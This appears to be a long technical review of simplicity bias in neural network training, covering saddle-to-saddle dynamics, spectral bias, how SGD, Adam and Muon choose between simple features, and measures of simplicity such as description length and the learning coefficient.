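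In the quadratic case, which includes attention without softmax, a unit that starts slightly ahead of the others pulls far ahead as it grows. The simplest version is dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at t = 499, when the second is only about 0.002. Under ordinary exponential growth, the second would have reached 0.5. A small difference in the random starting weights is therefore enough to make the heads develop one after another, even when all the patterns in the data are equally strong. In simulations with equally strong patterns, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention network kept its plateaus, though they were shorter. Adding heads shortened them further, but adding neurons to the linear network had little effect.

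Under the same theory, some networks should not behave this way. A network with large random starting weights usually begins far from all the paths, and the plateaus fade as the starting scale grows. Zhang, Saxe and Latham also doubt that tanh networks generally move from saddle to saddle. These networks start out with rank-one weights because tanh is nearly a straight line around zero, but its curvature soon pulls them off the path. A network that needs only one unit to fit the data, such as a linear network with a single output, has no stages to go through.

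Proofs that cover the whole course of training exist for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular kinds of data. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) list these results and call the general case, especially for deeper networks, "an open problem". Their theorem covers homogeneous networks near a saddle at which some neurons have zero weights. Training stays near this saddle for a long time, while the small weights settle into a direction without growing much. In their experiments, training then moved toward another saddle of the same kind, but they could not prove that this happens.

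For deep ReLU networks, theorists have so far proved most about the first step. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied the direction in which the loss falls fastest as training leaves the saddle at zero. In that direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. This biases the weights towards rank one, but the guaranteed bias is mild, with a factor of only 2 at layer 16. Bantzis and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that training then visits saddles of increasing rank.

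Two other approaches are more general but less detailed. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) approximates gradient flow in two-layer networks with two alternating steps. During a plateau, the dormant neurons turn towards whatever would reduce the error most, and during a drop the active neurons fit it. This approximation predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves, without assuming any special structure in the data, that two-layer networks with small weights have a simplicity bias, but the proof does not identify the features that the network learns.

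### Low frequencies and simple statistics

Networks also tend to learn simple patterns first when "simple" means that the output changes slowly as the input changes. A network trained to fit a slow wave with a fast ripple on top usually fits the slow wave first. Rahaman and colleagues named this *spectral bias* in 2019, and it is also known as the frequency principle.

Spectral bias does not depend on saddles. In the lazy regime, where a network behaves like a linear model in its parameters, the error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt). The rate λ of each component depends on the architecture and the data, and in common architectures smooth components tend to have the largest rates. If two components have rates of 4 and 1, their errors halve at t = 0.17 and t = 0.69. Both errors start shrinking immediately, so the loss curve has no plateau even though the network learns one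 component faster. Stopping training early can help with noisy data partly because noise often consists largely of high frequencies that the network hasn't fitted yet.

A third ordering concerns the statistics of the data. First-order statistics are averages, such as the mean brightness of each pixel in pictures of cats. Second-order statistics describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and higher-order statistics describe larger groups of pixels. Refinetti and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent learn lower-order statistics before higher-order ones. Belrose and colleagues found the same progression in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) extends the finding to transformers.

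The linear calculation makes this plausible. Suppose a feature is 0 in "yes" examples and −1 or 1 equally often in "no" examples. The feature determines the label, but its average is 0 in both classes, so its correlation with the label is zero. It would therefore have s = 0 in a linear network, which would never learn it. A ReLU network can learn it, but has to use the spread of the values rather than their average. If another feature has different averages in the two classes, the network starts learning that one earlier.

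### When the simplest feature crowds out the rest

Early work mainly used the preference for simple patterns to explain why networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this preference can also do harm. They built datasets with several features, each enough to determine the label, and measured a feature's simplicity by how many linear pieces a classifier needs to use it.

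Shah and colleagues used a dataset in which each example had 50 coordinates. The first coordinate was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated them. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated across five separate intervals. The researchers rotated the data at random so that no coordinate stood out as a separate input. To test whether a trained network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values across the test examples, which breaks its link with the label.

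When Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature, the networks' AUC fell to 0.5, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled all 49 complex features instead, it stayed at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for wide fully connected networks even with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them once the simple one was removed.

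In a second dataset, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly from the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to use. Tests on images with the usual pairing would reveal no problem, but when the digit and vehicle disagree, the networks' answers follow the digit.

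The preference for simple features persisted even when it lowered accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each complex feature (now with seven intervals) still predicted all of them. Six fully connected networks, tuned over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, got 94% to 95% of the test examples right and fell to chance when the noisy feature was shuffled. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had presumably memorised most of the examples that the simple feature left ambiguous instead of learning a better rule. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) got the networks to use the complex features.

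Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a two-layer ReLU network trained on one linear feature, one three-interval feature and noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the three-interval feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. A wide-margin classifier would use both features. This is consistent with the margin theorems, which for networks guarantee only a KKT point, not the widest margin.

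These datasets are artificial, and their features are unusually easy to separate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the early demonstrations relied on such data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They defined features for networks with one hidden layer and established the bias in those networks.

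A test with larger image models gave mixed results. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, used CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions. They replaced the ReLUs in some of these models with a smoother function and then trained the models further on CIFAR-10. They measured simplicity by how strongly a model reacts to low-frequency changes in an image compared with high-frequency ones. For the model built on ResNet-50, an image network with 50 layers, accuracy changed as follows:

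| Smoothing parameter β | Low/high sensitivity ratio | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary ReLU) | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 26.6% |

CIFAR-10.1 and 10.2 are test sets that differ somewhat from the training images. PGD is an attack that uses the model's gradient to find tiny pixel changes that cause mistakes. So a stronger preference for low frequencies helped with shifted images but hurt under attack. The harm under attack fits the warning from Shah and colleagues that simple solutions are fragile. The benefit on shifted images limits that warning but doesn't refute it, because these test sets don't deliberately break the link between a simple feature and the label. The two studies also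 mean different things by "simple".

The evidence is weaker for a harder dataset of wildlife photographs, though Chang and colleagues conclude that a stronger simplicity bias helps there too. At the best setting for the ResNet-50 model, the score improved only on photographs similar to the training data, and on photographs unlike the training data it fell from 27.4 to 27.0. For a vision transformer, the score on the unlike photographs rose by about two points whether they strengthened or weakened the bias, which looks more like noise than a trend.

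### Learned first or kept at the end

In the linear example, the network learned the weak pattern late but completely, so the finished network doesn't show which pattern it learned first. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, the networks never learned the complex features. A small change to the example reproduces both outcomes.

Suppose the two patterns no longer have separate targets but both help to predict the same one, which equals 1. The prediction is 4u₁ + u₂, and the error is e = 1 − 4u₁ − u₂. The same steps as before give

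du₁/dt = 8u₁e and du₂/dt = 2u₂e.

Both patterns now depend on the same error, and they stop growing when that error reaches zero. When both start at 0.001, training ends with the strong pattern supplying 99.6% of the prediction and the weak one 0.4%. Longer training would not change these shares, because no error remains. With separate targets, the weak pattern had its own error, which remained until the network learned the pattern.

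Whether a network keeps only what it learned first therefore depends partly on redundancy in the data. If the early pattern explains all the data, the network may never learn the later one. If the early pattern leaves errors that the later one would fix, those errors continue to drive training. Even then, as the noisy dataset shows, a large network may memorise the leftover examples instead of learning the later pattern.

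The design of the model also affects what it eventually learns. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied Chronos-Bolt, a forecasting model that reads a series in patches of consecutive values. On signals made of a slow and a fast wave, a fully trained version with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while a version that read one value at a time could follow it. Both versions may learn low frequencies first, but the one with large patches did not go on to learn the high frequencies well.

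Training does not always favour the feature that looks like a shortcut. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the label. The pixel seems much simpler than the digit's shape, but a convolutional network trained with stochastic gradient descent relied on the shape first and began using the pixel later. At the end of training, it still followed the shape more often when the two disagreed. Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by signal strength, as in the linear theory. The digit gives the stronger signal because it covers many pixels, but making the single pixel brighter can reverse the advantage. The result also depended on the optimiser. On the same pictures, a network trained with Muon, which learns features at more equal speeds, ended up following the pixel more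 often than the shape.

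## Does the preference come from gradient descent, the optimiser or the network itself?

On the digit pictures with an added pixel, switching from SGD to Muon changed which feature the trained network used, so at least part of the preference comes from the optimiser. Another part may exist before training begins, because a network's design can make some functions far more common than others among its possible parameter settings. Any procedure that searches those settings is then more likely to find the common functions.

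### Drawing parameters at random

A simple example is a single neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, that outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c is positive and "no" otherwise. The four possible input pairs allow 16 different functions. When w₁, w₂ and c are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, "always yes" and "always no" each come up in about 28% of draws. "Yes only if both inputs are 1" comes up in about 1.5%. "Yes if exactly one input is 1" never comes up, because a single neuron cannot compute it.

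Researchers call the rule that turns each parameter setting into a function the *parameter-function map*. The probability P(f) that a random draw produces the function f measures how much of the parameter space f takes up, an idea that singular learning theory refines. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2018 that for ReLU networks

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f in bits, and a and b are constants. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. A simple function may still be rare, but a complex one cannot be common.

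Ideally, K would be the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the function's outputs. No algorithm can compute this in general, so researchers instead list the function's outputs for all inputs in a fixed order and apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. This measure is roughly the number of new fragments that appear when reading the list from left to right. A list such as 010101… contains far fewer new fragments than a random list.

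Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), sampled 100 million parameter settings for a network with ten layers of 40 neurons and seven inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions with an output of 0 or 1. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

The value of a matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the bound is tight, these functions together have a probability proportional to 2^K × 2^(−aK), or 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1 the exponentials cancel, so a random draw is about as likely to be simple as complex. With a = 0.8, the functions with K = 120 are together about a million times more likely than those with K = 20, even though each one is much less likely.

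### Fitting the data without gradients

Most random settings of a network's weights don't fit the training data. Suppose someone keeps drawing settings until one fits every training example, records the function it computes, and starts again. The frequency of each function shows what the network alone would favour. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared these frequencies with how often gradient training reaches each function from random starting weights. Mingard and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that the two sets of frequencies were roughly equal for many datasets and architectures.

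Chiang and colleagues tested gradient descent's role by training networks with methods that use the loss but not its gradient. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that these methods produced networks that generalised well as often as gradient descent did. Gradient descent therefore isn't necessary for good generalisation, at least on the problems where networks have been successfully trained without it.

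These results left open whether the bias towards simple functions was the cause, because nobody had been able to change its strength much. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in tanh networks by drawing the random weights from a wider bell curve, which puts the networks in a "chaotic" regime. For ReLU networks, the width of the bell curve makes almost no difference.

In one experiment, tanh networks trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until they got every training answer right, and were then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training data, and a learner that picked one uniformly at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with a weight spread of 1 did well on simple target functions, and the function they learned most often was usually simpler than the target. With a spread of 8, the learned functions were usually more complex than the target,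 and the networks made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both did badly on very complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the second kind of network produces the simplest functions about 10^25 times more often than an average function. But this preference isn't strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions, and stochastic gradient descent could not make up the difference.

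They also predicted how complex the learned functions would be without simulating any training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random draws at that level by the chance that the best functions there fit the training examples. The result closely matched 1,000 training runs for several targets and training-set sizes. This is good evidence that the network supplies much of the bias, but the calculation uses the target's outputs on all 128 inputs, so it requires already knowing the right answers. It also predicts only the functions' complexity, and two equally complex functions can disagree on most inputs.

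The weight spread also sets the scale of the weights at the start of training, and in the diagonal linear network that scale alone changed which solution gradient descent reached. Varying the spread therefore doesn't separate the network's effect from the effect of the starting weights, although the match with the sampling prediction makes the network the more likely explanation here. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, a larger spread also led to worse generalisation, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

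### Which networks favour simple functions?

Networks with random weights don't all produce simple functions. Teney and colleagues evaluated such networks on a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures largely agreed.

ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight size tested. Networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian activations (which respond only around one value) produced much more complex functions as depth or weight size increased. The reason is easiest to see in one neuron without a bias term, where multiplying the weight by ten makes a ReLU's output ten times larger but leaves its shape unchanged. The same change turns the gentle slope of a tanh into an abrupt step.

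Other parts of the architecture also affect complexity. Skip connections lowered it for all activation functions, because they let the input bypass some of the nonlinear layers. Layer normalisation almost removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Adding neurons to a layer made no difference, although it increases the number of functions the network can represent. Transformers with random weights also produced low-complexity sequences.

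Teney and colleagues then built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its parameters set the strength of each frequency directly, so random weights give a pattern that looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the result is "practically useless". The optimiser was ordinary gradient descent, so gradient descent alone did not supply a useful simplicity bias.

Training settings can strengthen a preference the network already has. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) gives an example using a simplified network with discrete weights. Functions with short logical formulas take up exponentially more of this network's parameter space, and they need the smallest weights. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, therefore strengthens the preference for these functions.

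### Why Adam can find a different boundary

The case for the optimiser rests on experiments that change the rule for updating weights but keep the network and data the same. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so parameters with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. Without the running averages, Adam becomes *sign descent*, in which every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

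*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared these rules on data with three clusters. With the same proportions as one of its experiments, the two "yes" clusters are centred on (3, 4) and (3, −4), the "no" cluster is centred on (−5, 0), and each cluster has a spread of 4/3. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with fixed output weights.

A neuron that pushes towards "yes" and whose weights point 20° above the horizontal is active on nearly all of the upper cluster and 86% of the lower one. Both clusters pull its weights to the right, but one also pulls them up and the other down, so the vertical pulls almost cancel. The average pull is (1.47, 0.16), which points 6° above the horizontal. Gradient descent follows this pull, so the neuron turns towards the horizontal axis. Sign descent replaces the pull with its signs, (1, 1), so the neuron turns up towards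 45°.

With gradient descent, every neuron ends up on the horizontal axis, and the network outputs "yes" when x₁ is positive. With sign descent, the "yes" neurons split between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the network outputs "yes" when 3x₁ + |x₂| is positive. This second boundary is bent rather than straight, and it is closer to the best possible boundary. For the input (−1, 4), gradient descent gives "no" and sign descent gives "yes", which is the label of the nearest cluster.

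The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and clusters that are neither too close together nor too far apart. For Adam with its running averages, Vasudeva and colleagues proved a similar result only for clusters with no spread, where the two boundaries differ less. Simulations with limited data and an ordinary loss showed the same contrast, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher, so two clearly different rules can have almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

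### Does Adam resist spurious correlations?

The difference is larger when the test data break a link that held in training. Such a link is a *spurious correlation*. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on several datasets with one and report these accuracies:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit-and-vehicle images, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
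| The same, after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Birds on misleading backgrounds, worst group | 72.0% ± 0.9 | 73.4% ± 2.6 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs, worst group | 67.6% ± 3.1 | 68.2% ± 2.7 |
| Relations between sentences, worst group | 54.4% ± 1.6 | 67.2% ± 1.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 43.7% ± 4.2 | 69.6% ± 2.2 |

The "worst group" is the group with the lowest accuracy, typically one in which the spurious feature points to the wrong answer. The digit-and-vehicle images follow Shah and colleagues' design, but the digit now predicts the label only 95% of the time, while the vehicle always does. Adam improved worst-group accuracy, but its network still got most of that group wrong. When the digit predicted 99% of the labels, worst-group accuracy was close to zero with either optimiser. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data showed that the Adam-trained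 network nevertheless held more usable information about the vehicles.

The differences are within the error bars for the birds and the celebrity photographs, but much larger for the two text tasks, which used the language model BERT. On the toxic comments, SGD's average accuracy across groups was also about 11 points lower, so part of that gap may reflect how poorly SGD trained the model in general.

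SGD can also outperform other optimisers, since it does well when the strongest signal is the one that matters and badly when that signal is spurious. When Dragutinović and colleagues tested their networks on digits without the added pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Adam or Muon as long as the pixel had been dim in training. Once the pixel was bright enough, Muon did better than SGD. Vasudeva and colleagues used a coloured patch of four pixels, which presumably gave a stronger signal.

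### Muon learns patterns in parallel

Muon goes further than Adam by treating each weight matrix as a whole. It breaks the gradient matrix into its singular directions and sets every non-zero singular value to about 1. The weights then move equally fast in all these directions, however strong the corresponding patterns in the data are.

In the linear network with patterns of strength 4 and 1, simplified Muon removes the weak pattern's delay. Each pattern's two weights grow at speed 1 until the error is gone, whatever the size of the error or of the other weight, so the pattern's strength is

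u(t) = (√u₀ + t)².

From u₀ = 0.001, the two patterns follow the same curve until the weak one is complete at t = 0.97. The strong one takes until t = 1.97, since it has further to go. Gradient descent learned the strong pattern first, then the weak one after a plateau. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that, in a simplified attention layer without softmax, the heads also grow together instead of one after another. The proof assumes that the starting weights already separate the patterns.

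Learning everything at once can make it harder to find structure that several tasks share. In one experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a linear network had seven input formats, seven output formats and a shared hidden layer. Each input format had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, but the correct output for each number was always the same. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of formats. The network trained with SGD also gave correct outputs for the other 35, but the one trained with simplified Muon did not, although it fitted the training combinations perfectly. The hidden layer had a rank of about 4 with SGD, which is all the task needs, and a much higher effective rank with simplified Muon.

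They found a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of a fixed size. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and was tested on −2, as in 8, 6, 4, 2. The model handled −2 nearly as well as 2 when trained with SGD, but did poorly when trained with full Muon. The question matters in practice because developers have adopted Muon for systems including the large language model DeepSeek-V4.

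### Small batches bring back the order

The theory of parallel learning assumes that each update uses the whole dataset, so it leaves out the noise from small batches. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, October 2026) showed that this noise can restore the order in which networks learn strong patterns first.

Suppose two patterns have errors of 4 and 1. Without noise, taking the sign turns both into 1. If random noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added first, the sign is positive about 66% of the time for the first pattern and 54% for the second, so the average pushes are 0.31 and 0.08. Their ratio is close to 4 again, because when the noise is large, the chance of getting the right sign depends on the size of the error.

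With strong noise and a suitable rescaling of time, Jacobs and Burkholz derive

du/dt = √u·(s − u),

whereas gradient descent has u in place of √u. Starting from 0.001, the pattern of strength 4 is half learned at 0.87 and the pattern of strength 1 at 1.70. The order is back, but much smaller starting weights hardly change these times, so the formula doesn't produce long plateaus. In their simulations the delays were more pronounced than this, which Jacobs and Burkholz think may be because real batch noise has more structure than their model of it. In deeper linear networks, the formula moves closer to that of gradient descent in a two-layer one.

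Restoring the order doesn't mean restoring the same solution. For a diagonal linear network, Muon amounts to sign descent. Training this network from tiny weights on the single point (1, 2) with target 5 gives three different perfect fits:

| Update rule | Final weights | Prediction on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 2.5) | −2.5 |
| Sign descent without noise | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
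| Sign descent with strong noise | (0.56, 2.22) | −1.11 |

Gradient descent ignores the smaller input, as before, and noiseless sign descent treats the two equally. The noisy version falls in between. Jacobs and Burkholz prove that it minimises the sum of |wᵢ|^(3/2), whereas gradient descent minimises the sum of |wᵢ|. The exponent approaches 1 as diagonal networks get deeper. In an experiment with 20 layers, small batches recovered a target with five non-zero weights, while full-batch training fitted the data with many non-zero weights.

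The evidence from larger models is mixed. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a vision transformer with Muon and measured its *effective rank*, a smoothed count of the directions a matrix uses. The effective rank of the part of attention that compares items rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they also increased the learning rate. Each run used the same amount of text, so larger batches also meant fewer updates.

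Small batches don't always remove the difference between optimisers. Dragutinović and colleagues used them for the digit pictures and the task with seven formats, and Muon and its simplified form still behaved differently from SGD. The October result requires noise that is large compared with the gradient, which a small batch doesn't guarantee. Vasudeva and colleagues saw a partial effect with Adam, whose boundary bent less with batches of 50 than with the full dataset, but still more than SGD's.

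### How far do the two sides conflict?

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things. Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to improve one that already does, and they address only the first question. In their seven-input system, the alternative to a simple function is usually one that looks random. In the comparison of Adam and gradient descent, the alternatives were a straight boundary and one with a bend, both very simple compared with most functions that fit the data. A network can make complex functions extremely unlikely while the optimiser still determines which of two simple ones is learned. This would also explain why Mingard and colleagues saw broadly the same behaviour when they changed the optimiser. They measured average error and complexity, and neither shows which of several simple functions a run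 has learned.

The data also matters. Experiments on optimisers often use data built so that two simple rules both fit, because a small difference in preference is most visible there. Such cases may be unusual among all possible tasks, but they make behaviour on unfamiliar inputs hardest to predict. Knowing that the network favours simple functions isn't enough to predict whether a run will follow the digit or the vehicle.

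The two sides do conflict on one point, which is whether the choice of optimiser affects the function that training reaches. Random sampling doesn't use an optimiser, so its frequencies are the same whichever one is used for training. If SGD and Adam reach different functions with the same network and data, sampling cannot match both. The claim that training resembles sampling must therefore have limits. Mingard places them where networks begin to learn features, meaning that their hidden layers change substantially during training. In very wide networks that don't learn features, he finds that stochastic optimisers do behave approximately like random sampling. The proofs about sign descent concern networks that do learn features, because they start from small weights, where the hidden neurons' weights change direction substantially during training.

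Large language models probably belong on the feature-learning side. Mingard and colleagues themselves suspect that much of the progress of models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the simplicity bias the network has before training. They cannot test this with their method, because randomly drawn networks would practically never fit a language model's training data.

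## Can simplicity be measured well enough to forecast which solution wins?

To forecast whether a network will follow the digit or the vehicle, one needs a score for how simple each candidate solution is, and a rule for weighing that score against how well the candidate fits the data. Researchers use several scores:

| Measure | A solution is simple if | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | a short message specifies it | No algorithm finds the shortest message in general |
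| Frequency content | its output changes slowly as the input changes | Hard to compute when there are many inputs |
| Effective degree | low-degree polynomials describe its output between data points | Covers only the paths that someone samples |
| Rank | its weight matrices use few directions | Can change while the function stays the same |
| Learning coefficient λ | many nearby parameter settings fit almost as well | Theorists know its exact value for few networks |

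The effective degree is the newest of these. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compute it in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* by blending two data points in varying proportions and recording how the network's output changes. They then fit a sum of standard polynomial curves of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on to the output. The normalised score is the average degree of these curves, weighted by the size of their coefficients. For example, if the degree-1 curve has a coefficient of 2 and the degree-3 curve has a coefficient of 0.5, the score is (2·1 + 0.5·3)/2.5 = 1.4. Averaging over many pairs of data points gives the score for the network.

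### Measures that disagree

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 127. Function A outputs "yes" for every odd number, while function B starts at "no" and switches at 20 arbitrary places. A has the shorter description, because its rule is just "yes if odd", while listing B's switching points takes about 76 bits. But A's output changes 127 times and B's only 20 times, so B is simpler when measured by frequency content. If both functions fit the training data, the two measures give opposite forecasts of which one training will find.

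Measures of simplicity also give conflicting results for real networks. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and gets new ones right only after much more training on the same data. Zhang and colleagues followed a network that learned division modulo 97 from 30% of the possible cases. Its effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the loss on new examples dropped, and then fell. The L2 norm of its weights rose throughout. The final network is therefore simpler than the one at the peak by effective degree, but more complex by norm.

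They found another conflict when they compared versions of the image model CLIP from different fine-tuning runs. Among the versions fine-tuned on blended pairs of images, those with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, while those with greater sharpness tended to have a smaller one. Effective degree was the better guide to accuracy in both cases. But Zhang and colleagues warn that it can fail when the simpler features are easy to exploit but unreliable.

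### Paying for a rule in bits

The *minimum description length* principle is a way to weigh simplicity against fit. Suppose we want to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. The message first describes a rule for predicting the labels, then gives the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while a full rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. An ideal code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p. With the shortcut, a label therefore takes about 0.15 bits when the shortcut is right and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, which averages 0.9·0.15 + 0.1·3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits per example. With the full rule, the labels need no extra bits because there are no mistakes to correct. Listing the labels without any rule takes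 1 bit per example if "yes" and "no" are equally common.

| Examples | List the labels | Shortcut | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 bits | 29 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 67 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 489 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 2,090 | 2,090 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 5,000 bits | 2,365 bits | 1,000 bits |

Memorising the labels by listing them gives the shortest description up to about 38 examples. The shortcut then gives the shortest description up to about 2,090 examples, when correcting its mistakes has taken as many bits as the 980 extra bits needed to state the full rule. If the shortcut were right 99% of the time, the full rule would give a shorter description only after about 12,130 examples. If the shortcut were always right, as in the first datasets of Shah and colleagues, the full rule would never give a shorter description than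 the shortcut.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) proposed in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that trained networks roughly favour the solution that gives the shortest total description of the data. If so, the feature a network relies on should depend on the amount of data, because a complex feature shortens the total only when there is enough data to offset the length of describing the feature itself. More data should therefore help when it leads the network to use a complex feature that is reliable, and harm when that feature works only in the training environment.

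They tested both predictions on pictures of handwritten digits, training networks to say whether the digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit always matched the label, and its colour matched it 75% of the time. In the other, they made 15% of the labels disagree with the digit, so a network using the digit alone could reach only 85% accuracy. Colour was now useful only in combination with a watermark, a column of pixels at the edge of the picture that determined which label each colour indicated. To use the watermark, the network had to learn 100 arbitrary patterns, and what it learned would not carry over to new ones.

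Marty and colleagues used *prequential coding* to estimate the complexity of each feature. They trained networks on samples of increasing size in which only that feature predicted the label. At each size, they measured how much higher the network's loss was on further examples than that of a fully trained network. The sum of these excess losses is the feature's complexity in bits, so a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

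The networks trained on all features together behaved largely as predicted. In the first experiment, they relied on colour when data was scarce and on the digit when there was more. In the second, they relied on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes and on the watermark at large ones. When colour was less reliable, the networks switched to the digit with less data. When there were more watermark patterns, they needed more data to switch from the digit to the watermark. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

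This is good evidence that a measure of simplicity can forecast which feature a network will use, but the forecast took a lot of preparation. Marty and colleagues already knew the candidate features and could build datasets that isolated each one. Every point on a cost curve required training a network from scratch, so they used only small fully connected networks. Average reliance shifted gradually near a switching point, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. Because they averaged the results over three to ten runs at each data size, the experiment doesn't show whether individual runs near that point would agree.

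### How much of parameter space a solution takes up

Prequential coding treats the network as a black box. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, instead measures complexity from the loss around a particular parameter setting. It is a more local approach than the parameter-function map, which is used to estimate how much of the parameter space produces a given function.

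The *local learning coefficient* λ describes how the volume of good parameter settings around a trained solution shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's, then for small ε, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. For one weight w with loss w², the acceptable settings run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2·ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, the length is 2·ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second weight needs less precision and contributes less to λ.

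A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. If every weight matters in the ordinary way, λ is half the number of weights. In neural networks it is usually lower, because many combinations of weights can change without changing the output. Solutions with a lot of this freedom are called *degenerate*. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived λ for two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. In the typical case, a neuron with d input weights and p output weights adds (d + p − 1)/2 to λ. They subtract 1 because doubling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the function unchanged.

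The learning coefficient λ differs from ordinary flatness. In the earlier model that outputs the product ab, the solution (1, 1) was flatter than (3, 1/3), but both have λ = 1/2, because the acceptable settings around each form a strip whose width shrinks like √ε. Rescaling the parameters doesn't change λ, which is an advantage.

### Why a less accurate solution can win

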